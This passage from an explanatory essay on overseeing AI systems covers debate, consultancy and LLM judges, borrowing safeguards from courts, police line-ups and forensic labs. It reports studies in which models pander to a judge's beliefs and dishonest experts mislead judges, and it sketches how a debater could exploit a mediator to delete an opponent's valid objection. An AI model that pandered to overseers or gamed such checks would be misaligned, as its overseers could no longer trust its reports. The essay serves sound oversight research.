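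This loses some of the efficiency that made the protocol attractive. The verifier would have to check 256 steps instead of one to guarantee catching a slant of 1/(16*d*), and 1,024 steps for a slant half that size.

### When the overseer asks the questions

A debater's opponent has an incentive to expose weak claims, but an overseer questioning a consultant may reveal their own guess, as in "The brother took the letter, didn't he?" The more readily the consultant would agree with a false suggestion, the weaker the evidence a "yes" provides.

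Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the brother took the letter. If the consultant would agree with this suggestion 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false, its agreement should raise the overseer's estimate only to 63 per cent. An overseer who assumes that the consultant would agree with a false suggestion only 20 per cent of the time would raise the estimate to 87 per cent.

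The most direct evidence that models adapt to a judge's beliefs comes from a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues. When given a description of the judge, both debaters and consultants tended to choose the side that judge would favour. Without a description, they rarely left the side they had originally favoured. Facing an opponent did not consistently discourage switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

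The experiment strongly encouraged the models to adapt to the judge. The prompt told them to convince the judge and described the judge's character, whereas an overseer's question usually gives only a hint. The judge that decided the cases did not play that character and was instructed to be objective, so the results do not show whether pandering works.

Other studies do not fill this gap. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debaters could see the probabilities that judges posted, but the judges started with almost no opinion, giving initial probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent in 91 per cent of debates. Even so, the researchers attributed about a quarter of the wrong verdicts in each format partly to a dishonest expert who appealed to the judge's false intuition. Each format had only about 25 wrong verdicts, and the study did not test whether the experts learned of these intuitions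 from the judge's questions.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues recruited judges with stronger prior beliefs but did not disclose those beliefs to the debaters. Consultancy did not help people correct their mistakes. Their accuracy was 51 per cent before it and 49 per cent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any of several weaknesses in consultancy could explain this.

None of these experiments compared leading and neutral versions of an overseer's question, so there is little evidence that leading questions draw false agreement from consultants. A researcher could test this by copying a consultant before the overseer has given any opinion, then asking one copy the leading version and another the neutral version. This would apply Barnes and colleagues' method to the overseer's hints.

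Hiding the overseer's views altogether would make it harder for an honest debater to address what the judge has misunderstood. Michael and colleagues let judges state their beliefs partly so that debaters could understand them.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial questioning

Common-law trials are adversarial, with each side presenting its own evidence and questioning the other's witnesses. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral magistrate runs the investigation. Consultancy resembles an inquisitorial system in that the judge asks the questions, but the judge has no independent access to the evidence, and the only expert is defending an assigned answer.

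In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right in 84 per cent of debates between people and 74 per cent of consultancies with a person. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but the judge had to guess what was missing from a story only the consultant had read. In a debate, the opposing debater had also read the story and could quote the missing passage.

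Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 took the experts' roles. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. They did better when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than the right one (74 per cent), perhaps because they could catch it in an obvious lie.

Critics of adversarial trials object that the better or richer lawyer may win. Michael and colleagues point out that developers can reduce this problem by using the same model for both sides. A neutral AI magistrate is harder to provide, because developers would first have to train a system to seek the truth, which is what debate is supposed to help them do.

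In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the experts cooperate instead. Two strong models that disagree about a question look for the point their disagreement depends on. After each of up to five rounds, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker model then reads the discussion and answers the question. The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one expert was initially right. The table shows average accuracy, with a coin toss for comparison.

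| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Weak judge without help | 19.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Coin toss between the experts' answers | 50% |
| Weak judge after reading two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Weak judge after a cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| Always taking the more accurate expert's answer | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set. But the weak judges contributed little. One accepted the experts' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the result depended mainly on which expert gave way. GPT-4o gave way in 86 per cent of its decisions, switching from a wrong answer to the right one in 50 per cent and from the right answer to a wrong one in 36 per cent. An expert that agrees so readily provides little protection against a partner that is confident but wrong. With stronger judges, debate was about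 three percentage points more accurate than cooperation.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are generally honest, whereas debate and consultancy are meant to work when an expert is dishonest. Their judge could not ask questions, so they compared adversarial and cooperative experts, which leaves open whether a neutral questioner would do better than an opposing one.

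## Controlling what the judge is asked and shown

Developers choose every word an LLM judge reads and can start a new conversation for each item, so they have far more control over a judge than a court or police force has over a witness. Courts, police and forensic laboratories use several safeguards to prevent suggestion before anyone answers, and each could plausibly be adapted for AI judges. Researchers have tested parts of these adaptations, mostly in experiments on bias and seldom as working procedures.

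### Asking the question both ways

A lawyer may have to rephrase a leading question, and police guidance goes further by recommending open-ended ones. Loftus's experiments with questions that assumed false facts support this advice. But a benchmark needs verdicts that can be counted, so a task author usually can't ask "What do you think of this answer?" The nearest equivalent is to ask a neutral closed question in both its positive and negative forms, and to have a person review any item on which the judge contradicts itself.

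Hwang and colleagues built such pairs for their experiments and describe them as a "diagnostic stress test" for auditing judges. They did not try using contradictions to decide which verdicts in a live evaluation need review, but this step is easy to add. A judge as consistent as GPT-5 would give contradictory verdicts on about 60 of 1,000 answers. If the two wordings are equally accurate, a developer who used only one would keep about 30 wrong verdicts on those items that a careful reviewer could have corrected. Using both wordings takes twice as many calls to the judge, plus 60 reviews. If the verdicts are contradictory on half the items, the developer needs a different judge.

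Nobody can review every contradiction during training, when a judge may give millions of verdicts. A developer could average the two forms instead. Let *a* be 1 if the judge says yes to "Is this answer truthful?" and 0 if it says no, and let *b* be the same for "Is this answer untruthful?" The reward is then

r = (a + 1 − b) / 2

The reward is 1 or 0 when the judge's answers are consistent and ½ when they contradict each other. If a model learned to write false answers that made the judge say yes to whichever question it was asked, it would get only half the reward it would get from the positive question alone. No published training run seems to use this reward.

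Hwang and colleagues found that a judge's tendency to say yes depends on the task as well as the model. After they allowed for each model's general leaning, the judges gave extra yes answers to questions about toxicity and grammar, and extra no answers to questions about truthfulness and jailbreaks. So although it would take less work to measure the tendency once and correct for it afterwards, a correction measured on grammar could make verdicts on jailbreaks worse.

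Asking a question both ways also fails to detect any suggestion that the two forms share. "Is the most serious error in this answer a factual one?" and "Is the most serious error in this answer a non-factual one?" both assume an error, and a judge could reply consistently to both even if the answer had none. The task author still has to list what each question assumes and ask about any disputed assumption separately.

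### Blind administration

In a police line-up, a witness looks at a suspect among "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. An officer who knows which person is the suspect can unintentionally reveal it through a glance or a change of tone. In a double-blind line-up, neither the witness nor the officer in charge knows who the suspect is.

According to Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, a research summary, officers who know the suspect's identity make witnesses more likely to choose the suspect, mainly by influencing those who would otherwise have chosen a filler. Police can recognise the choice of a filler as a mistake, but the choice of an innocent suspect looks like evidence of guilt. These officers also report the same witness behaviour differently depending on whether it concerns the suspect. For example, they are more likely to treat a hesitant remark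 as a positive identification if it is about the suspect.

An officer's reaction to an identification can also distort the evidence. In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield asked people to identify a culprit from a set of photographs that did not include him, so everyone who chose a photograph was wrong. They told some of these witnesses, "Good, you identified the suspect." Those witnesses later remembered being more certain and having a better view. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* reports that feedback also influenced 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom. Before these witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler (someone other than the suspect), their answers to several questions about their memory reliably distinguished the two groups.

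In 2020 Wells and five other researchers updated the American Psychology-Law Society's recommendations. Besides double-blind line-ups, they recommended recording the witness's confidence, filming the whole procedure, and not showing the same suspect to the same witness repeatedly.

An officer running a police lineup can reveal the suspect with a glance, but an LLM judge that reads only text can't see such cues, so the person who writes the text should be blinded. That person should have no stake in the verdict and should finish writing the question before seeing the responses. The prompt should not reveal which company's model wrote a response or what result anyone expects. Whoever interprets unclear verdicts should also be blinded, just as officers should not know which of a witness's hesitant remarks concern the suspect. Starting a new conversation for each item prevents praise for one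 verdict from influencing the next.

Research on expert witnesses suggests that good intentions are not enough to prevent bias. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which students played expert witnesses in an abuse case. The students were more likely to find the alleged victim's statement valid if the prosecution had hired them than if the defence had.

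The advice against repeated line-ups also applies to AI judges. Suppose an author tries five neutral wordings of a question and keeps the one with the highest pass rate. If pass rates vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of five will on average be about 2.3 points above the typical result. Asking repeatedly gets the author a favourable answer even though none of the questions is leading.

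Researchers have tested part of this safeguard by hiding or swapping the names of the models that wrote the answers, and newer judges reacted only slightly to the names. Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps to have the judge's questions written by people who don't know which result is wanted. A researcher could have two groups write judge prompts for the same answers, telling only one group which result its employer wants, and then compare the judge's verdicts with careful human labels.

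The main drawback of using a blind author is lost expertise. The people who know most about a safety test often work for the company that built the model, and an outsider may write a vaguer question. Teams also improve prompts by studying the judge's mistakes, but they can still do this with a separate set of practice items. If a language model drafts the question, the developer also has to keep the hoped-for answer out of that model's instructions. An instruction such as "Write a question to check that our new filter has solved the problem" reveals it.

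### Recording a verdict before seeing earlier ones

Blinding works for information that the judge never needs, but forensic examiners also have to use some information that can mislead them. A fingerprint examiner must eventually compare a smudged crime-scene print with a suspect's print, but seeing the suspect's print may lead the examiner to find matching features in the smudge. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an assessment that the FBI laboratory changed the order of its work partly because investigators found circular reasoning in that case.

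Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner studies and documents the evidence from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's sample.
2. The examiner records how confident each part of that analysis is.
3. The examiner then sees the suspect's sample and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the original analysis, within limits.

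An earlier version from 2008 let examiners make any change they documented. Dror and colleagues objected that documenting a biased change only makes it easier to see. They suggested capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to their analysis but not delete from it. Another option is to let examiners revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but prohibit changes to confident ones or require a colleague to review them blind.

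There is good evidence that what examiners are told can bias their judgments. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites research in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In a field study of firearms examiners, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, the odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times larger when the review was blind, meaning the reviewer didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. If non-blind reviewers disagreed in 5 per cent of cases, blind reviewers would disagree in about 21 per cent. The difference doesn't show which examiner was right, but it suggests that many non-blind reviews are not independent checks.

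Some forensic scientists object that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, who helped propose linear sequential unmasking. In Thompson's mathematical model, irrelevant information that leads an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Jurors may also count the same evidence twice. If an examiner declares a match partly because the suspect confessed, they may treat the match as independent support for the confession.

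Laboratories have found it hard to put the idea into practice. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, notes that laboratories had received little concrete guidance on an expanded version of the procedure. That version tells examiners to begin with the material that is most objective, most relevant and least biasing, but experts may disagree about which material that is. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's police interview. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some thought the recording was the most accurate evidence, and others feared that the child's visible emotion would bias them.

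Committing to an early verdict can also create bias. Otgaar and colleagues describe a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict before their final one. Those who first voted guilty were more likely to convict at the end.

AI judges offer a way around this, because a developer can run a fresh copy that has no access to the first verdict. One copy would judge the material without any earlier scores. A second would judge the same material with an earlier score and a statement of how accurate its grader usually is. The difference between their verdicts, after allowing for chance, would estimate the earlier score's effect. To adapt the rule about confidence, the developer could collect eight votes without the earlier score and eight with it. If a five-to-three majority for passing a response became a majority for failing it, the developer might accept the change. If the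 first eight votes had all favoured passing it and the majority still reversed, a person would review the response without seeing either result.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that earlier labels can stop a judge from correcting mistakes, so the first copy of the judge should not see them. In their experiments, calling a case a revision did no measurable harm on its own, since GPT-4.1 repeated 146 of the older model's 222 mistakes with or without that description.

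These experiments did not have a judge record its own verdict before seeing an earlier one. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested something closer to staged disclosure. In one arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 compared two answers and gave its evidence and verdict in a single call. In another, the judge first wrote down the evidence, and a second call reached a verdict from that record alone. Across a total of 24,000 judgments, restricting the judge to its record lowered agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points compared with the single call. It also raised the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers by 8 to 10 points.

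Singh's result is a reason for caution about one way of staging an evaluation, but it does not test linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner can return to the original mark during the comparison, whereas Singh's judge could no longer consult the answers. A developer who stages an evaluation should therefore save the judge's notes for later audits and still show the judge the full material at every stage.

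A developer can also show a judge a previous grader's reasons without the score. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), two LLM judges exchange comments after the researchers remove the numerical scores and replace every number in the text with a placeholder. This lets one judge point out a missed error without anchoring the other to a score such as "2 out of 5". But a comment such as "a poor answer with serious faults" still reveals the verdict, and replacing every number could remove the evidence in a dispute about arithmetic.

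Staging roughly doubles the number of calls, and adds more if the developer collects several votes each time. The extra calls are worthwhile only if the earlier verdict is useful. If it isn't, the developer can leave it out.

### More prejudicial than useful

Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a trial judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. The committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011) define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. If nobody disputes how a murder victim died, for example, a photograph of the wounds would add little to the pathologist's report, but it might make the jury angry enough to convict on weak evidence.

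The word "substantially" favours letting evidence in. Under the notes, courts should also consider whether other evidence could prove the same point and whether a jury instruction would control the harm. UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time*, a guide for North Carolina trial judges, also advises considering such a lesser remedy before excluding evidence. How well the rule works is hard to measure because courts rarely find out whether a verdict was correct.

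A task author can weigh usefulness against prejudice for each piece of context in a judge's prompt. The table gives suggestions for some common material.

| Material | Use to the judge | Main risk | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the model that wrote the answer | Usually none | Favouring or penalising a company | Leave out |
| Score from an unidentified grader | Little | Copying the score | Leave out |
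| Score from a grader of known accuracy | Sometimes considerable | Losing an independent check | Show only after recording a verdict |
| Reference solution | Usually considerable | Rejecting a valid alternative | Show, and state that other solutions may be correct |
| Short quotation chosen by a debater | Some | A misleading omission | Add the surrounding passage |

Another federal rule, Rule 106, is a model for handling quotations. In the text published by U.S. Courts, it lets a party respond to part of a statement by requiring the introduction of any other part that "in fairness" belongs with it. With an AI judge, adding the missing passage is often better than deleting the quotation, because the judge keeps the evidence and sees it in context.

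Exclusion can work better for an AI judge than for a jury because a developer can delete a sentence before the AI judge reads it. Rule 103(d) requires courts, as far as practicable, to prevent anyone from suggesting inadmissible evidence to the jury by any means, but if a witness blurts something out, the trial judge can only tell the jurors to disregard it. Kapetanovic and colleagues call leaving out irrelevant information "the direct safeguard", and their prompts without earlier scores in effect test it. The risk is that a developer deletes something useful, such as correct labels from a reliable grader.

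### Screening a debate

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed applying the law of evidence to debates between AI systems. He argued that trials are one of the few settings where people debate facts before human decision-makers, with high stakes and detailed limits on what they may say. Parliamentary debates can also have high stakes, but they have fewer such limits and aim less at the truth.

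O'Keefe saw two uses for the comparison. Researchers could study the kinds of argument that courts restrict, such as evidence of a person's character, statements made outside court, and attacks on a witness based on past convictions or religious beliefs. They could also apply similar rules in debates, either by training debaters to avoid these arguments or by having a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

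Some of the legal rules have counterparts in debate. "My opponent misled the judge in the last debate" is an argument from character and may distract from whether the present claim is true. "An expert assured me that this proof is correct" resembles hearsay, because the opponent cannot question the expert. The mediator could remove the expert's assurance but keep any reasons the debater gives for accepting the proof.

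A reader objected that evidence rules may have evolved to serve purposes of the legal system other than finding the truth, and that the people who changed the rules may have been wrong about what misleads juries. O'Keefe replied that the rules' stated aim is truth, that they admit most relevant evidence, and that their exceptions mainly guard against people's errors in reasoning. He conceded that some rules have other purposes. Attorney-client privilege, for instance, keeps conversations confidential to protect the relationship between client and lawyer, and courts interpret such privileges narrowly because they hide the truth.

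The committee notes in the U.S. Code call the admission of relevant evidence a basic part of any rational system, but they also explain that some rules exclude it because of "the demands of particular policies". For example, Rule 407 restricts evidence that someone made repairs after an accident, partly so that the fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage repairs. In a debate about whether a program had a bug, there is no such reason to hide that its author later fixed it. Researchers should therefore adopt only rules that have a plausible connection to accuracy.

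Even those rules address the weaknesses of human jurors. AI judges have different weaknesses, which also vary between models, as shown by the opposite ways models reacted to fake citations. A mediator needs a list of arguments that mislead the judge it protects, and researchers have to find those arguments by experiment.

Framing can also bias the mediator. In a jury trial, Rule 104(a) has the trial judge decide whether disputed evidence is admissible, without being bound by most evidence rules. The trial judge therefore has to read the disputed material, and the system relies on their training and experience to resist its influence. An LLM mediator may be no more resistant than the LLM judge, especially if both are versions of the same model. In training, debaters earn more reward when the mediator lets through their persuasive arguments, so they have an incentive to exploit its errors too.

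A debater might also use the mediator against its opponent. Suppose an honest critic writes, "The third line divides by zero, so the rest of this proof is worthless." The other debater complains that "worthless" is inflammatory, and the mediator removes the whole sentence, so the judge never learns about the division by zero. If that was the critic's only decisive objection, the judge hears no valid criticism of the flawed proof.

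The developer could make the mediator harder to exploit by showing it one statement at a time, without identifying the debater who wrote it or including arguments about whether to admit it. The developer could also require the mediator to choose from a fixed list of reasons for removal, delete the shortest possible passage and log every deletion for human auditors. However, a mediator that sees each statement on its own may wrongly remove one that looks irrelevant but answers an earlier point. No published study appears to have tested such a mediator in an AI debate.

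Simple rules that a program can enforce are safer because no argument can change the program's decision. A program can enforce word limits like those Kenton and colleagues put on critics, and it can check that a debater has quoted a document exactly. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* says that debaters should support factual claims with evidence such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. This reduces the need for a mediator to guess which claims are misleading, but a debater can still choose accurate evidence that leaves out the other side.

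### A protocol for one safety test

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot helps users get a forged identity document past a bank's checks. It has 300 responses to grade with an LLM judge, and it already has an older judge's verdicts on them. The following protocol combines the safeguards above, though no study has tested the whole combination. The numbers are illustrative.

1. An author with no stake in the result defines a "usable step" as an instruction specific enough for a reader to follow without further research. The author has not seen the responses and doesn't know whether the company expects the chatbot to do well.

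2. The author writes two questions that are exact opposites: "Does the response contain at least one usable step?" and "Is the response free of usable steps?" Neither question assumes that the chatbot helped or refused. If the company also wants to grade politeness, the judge does so in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments because an impression of one quality can influence the assessment of another, which psychologists call the halo effect.

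3. The team tries the questions on 50 other responses that people have already labelled. Before the trial, it decides how many errors and contradictions it will accept. The author may revise the questions at this stage, but not after the judge has seen any of the 300 test responses.

4. Each prompt contains the user's request, the chatbot's response, the definition and one of the two questions. It leaves out the chatbot's name, the older judge's verdict and any mention of a new safety filter. In a test that compared two responses, the team would also shuffle their order and save the random seed (the number that lets others reproduce the shuffle), as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* does.

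5. A fresh copy of the judge answers each prompt. It writes a short critique and then a yes or no on a separate last line. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a critique followed by a two-way verdict on a single criterion as a common arrangement for open-ended tasks.

6. A program reads the verdict from the last line. Reading the probabilities of the judge's first token would be cheaper, but Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, show that this can give the wrong verdict. When judges compared two responses, three Qwen3 models did not begin with a verdict on 12 to 49 per cent of pairs, and forcing a reading on those pairs returned whichever response came first. Judges also sometimes began with one verdict and reasoned their way to the other, on up to 5.5 per cent of pairs.

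7. The team saves both prompts, the complete outputs, the date, the exact version of the judge and its reasoning setting. Default settings are not a sufficient record. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the default reasoning effort was medium for two judges and high on DeepSeek's own service, while the service through which the researchers reached DeepSeek did not document its default.

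The program then combines the two answers as follows.

| Contains a usable step? | Free of usable steps? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Unsafe |
| No | Yes | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Human review |
| No | No | Human review |

Suppose the judge consistently finds 40 responses unsafe and 228 safe, and contradicts itself on the other 32, which is about the same inconsistency rate as GPT-5 had on jailbreak items. If the consistent verdicts are correct, the unsafe share before any review could be from 13 per cent (if all 32 are safe) to 24 per cent (if none are).

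The team mixes the 32 contradictory responses with 28 chosen at random from the other 268. The reviewers see the requests, the responses and the definition, but no verdicts, and they don't know which responses are the contradictory ones. Hiding the verdicts matters because people can defer to a machine as well. In the experiment on facial recognition, participants thought faces looked more alike when they believed the software had scored them as similar, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

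If the reviewers find 14 of the 32 responses with contradictory verdicts unsafe, the total judged unsafe rises to 54 out of 300, or 18 per cent. If they also disagree with the judge about one of the 28 other responses they review, that would suggest about ten errors among the 268 consistent verdicts, although an estimate based on a single disagreement is very rough. The company pays for 600 judge calls and 60 human reviews, plus the trial run.

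The team waits until this point to compare the results with the older judge's verdicts. It sends any new disagreements to reviewers, who again see neither verdict. The company publishes both questions, the number of contradictions, and the share of responses judged unsafe before and after review. If it later decides the definition was poor, it writes a new one, regrades all 300 responses and reports both sets of results.

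## Correcting a judge that has already been led

Developers apply neutral wording, blinding and exclusion before the AI judge answers. But they may notice a leading phrase only after the judge has graded thousands of responses, or be unable to cut a misleading passage without losing useful evidence. Courts have a similar problem when jurors hear something they should not have. They can tell the jurors to disregard it, let the other side reply, rely on the jurors to correct one another, or correct the verdict on appeal.

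### Instructions to disregard

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply better if the trial judge gives a reason. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes an experiment in which mock jurors who learned of a wiretap convicted less often if the trial judge called it unreliable than if the trial judge called it illegal. This distinction is sensible because an illegal recording may still be accurate.

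Legal training only partly protects judges from the influence of information they should ignore. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave hypothetical cases to serving trial judges. Settlement demands, privileged conversations and a plaintiff's criminal record all influenced their decisions, sometimes even after the judges had ruled the information inadmissible. The judges did ignore evidence that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer, and they set aside what a search had found when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds to conduct it. An AI model that both screens the evidence and gives the verdict might have the same difficulty, which is a reason to give those jobs to separate copies of the model.

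Sandberg and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction with four additions. Jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and gave advice to future jurors. The trial judge explained why the evidence was weak, and the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning it. In an experiment with 624 people, the odds of a conviction were 1.47 times higher with the ordinary instruction than with all four additions, a difference that only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test.

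However, the inadmissible evidence in that experiment, an old conviction, had no measurable effect on verdicts, so there was little bias to remove. Jurors who received the package convicted less often than those who never heard of the old conviction. The package may simply have made them more lenient.

### Warnings

Warnings have worked better on witnesses. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) analysed 25 publications in which researchers warned people about misinformation just before testing their memory. It measured misinformation's effect as an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer without misinformation divided by the odds with it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. For memory of the original details, the ratio was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one.

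Suppose witnesses who receive no false information answer 80 per cent of questions correctly, odds of 4 to 1. With an odds ratio of 3.40, misled witnesses would answer about 54 per cent correctly. A warning would raise that to about 73 per cent.

Blank and Launay say this cut the effect to 43 per cent of its size, because 1.47 is 43 per cent of 3.40. That understates the improvement, because a ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect. On the logarithmic scale they used to average the studies, about 31 per cent of the effect remained. For people's acceptance of the false details, where the ratio fell from 4.84 to 2.10, about 47 per cent remained.

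The warnings did little harm to witnesses' memory for details that nobody had misled them about. They worked best in three studies where the experimenters also explained why they had planted false information. More specific warnings were not reliably better than general ones. Spearing, Mah and colleagues point out in *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* that police could not give many of these warnings in a real investigation, because they rarely know that a particular source gave false information.

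Warnings may help witnesses more than jurors, because a witness can sometimes go back to the original memory, while jurors have to work out what their verdict would have been without the fact they were told to ignore. An LLM judge that still has the original text is in a better position than either, provided it uses that text.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with answers that cited outdated internet standards. Each judge could read summaries of the cited standard and its replacement. Some prompts also included an official-looking record. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it listed outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

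| Judge | Summaries only | Summaries and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, although Claude's improvement could be due to chance. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. Changing "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not help.

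The warning also brought back false alarms. Without the record, judges sometimes thought a newer standard had replaced an older one when it was only an update, and the record had prevented some of those mistakes. So the warned judges seem to have gone back to relying on the summaries instead of learning when to trust the record. Kapetanovic and colleagues also got mixed results when they told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores.

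The timing of the warning may also matter. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared warning a judge about a bias beforehand with having it criticise its own verdict and decide again. In one test, the wrong answer in each pair contained invented academic citations. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning beforehand | Self-criticism afterwards |
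|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

Claude got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong with the ordinary prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-criticism only 28. In its critiques, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question.

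Self-criticism was more dependable than the warning across the study's seven biases. It improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, while the warning improved 13 and made 7 slightly worse. But the citation test favours any judge that starts marking down answers with citations, because only the wrong answers had them. In an earlier experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol marked down good answers that contained fake citations, so it would have scored very well on this test.

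If a developer knows exactly which sentence misled the judge, deleting it and asking a fresh copy is simpler than either method. Warnings are more useful when the developer knows only that part of the context may be wrong.

### An opponent's reply

An opposing debater can point to a specific mistake and give the judge a reason to reject it. In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested whether this corrects beliefs that judges already hold. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

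About half the human judges began with the wrong general belief. Each judge chose between two specific claims, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the claims in three turns of up to 100 words each.

Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people), while consultancy left it about the same. Some of the gain could have come from people losing confidence in a wrong belief and guessing, which would move a group that starts at 41 per cent closer to 50. The improvement is better established than the final level of accuracy, because with so few participants 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than a coin toss or than the 48.8 per cent reached after consultancy.

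Other participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance.

Confident judgments were more reliable. In the pooled data from the debates and group discussions, people were right 61 per cent of the time overall and 75 per cent when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28 per cent of judgments were that confident. A developer could accept those and have the rest judged again, though a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

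Debate helped some LLM judges but not others. Carro and colleagues tested each model both as it was and with a system prompt that gave it a true or false general belief. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Judges with an assigned belief start near 50 because half of them received the false one.

| Judge | No assigned belief: before | After debate | Assigned belief: before | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
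| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

Debate produced statistically clear gains only for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. It did not significantly improve any of the three small open models, and it lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 72 to 48 per cent when the model had no assigned belief.

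In this study, the judges given a false belief in their prompt most closely resemble judges that have been led. Debate raised their accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 13 to 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Consultancy raised the accuracy of misled copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 11 to 21 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of correctly informed copies from 92 to 75 per cent.

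These figures may overstate how strongly the judges resisted correction. The prompt instructed them to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge might have kept a false answer because it was playing the assigned role. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these models already had the information, as their scores without an assigned belief show, and set it aside because of the prompt. If that explanation is right, a developer should remove the slant from the prompt rather than rely on a debate to correct the judge.

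### Panels of judges

Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time.

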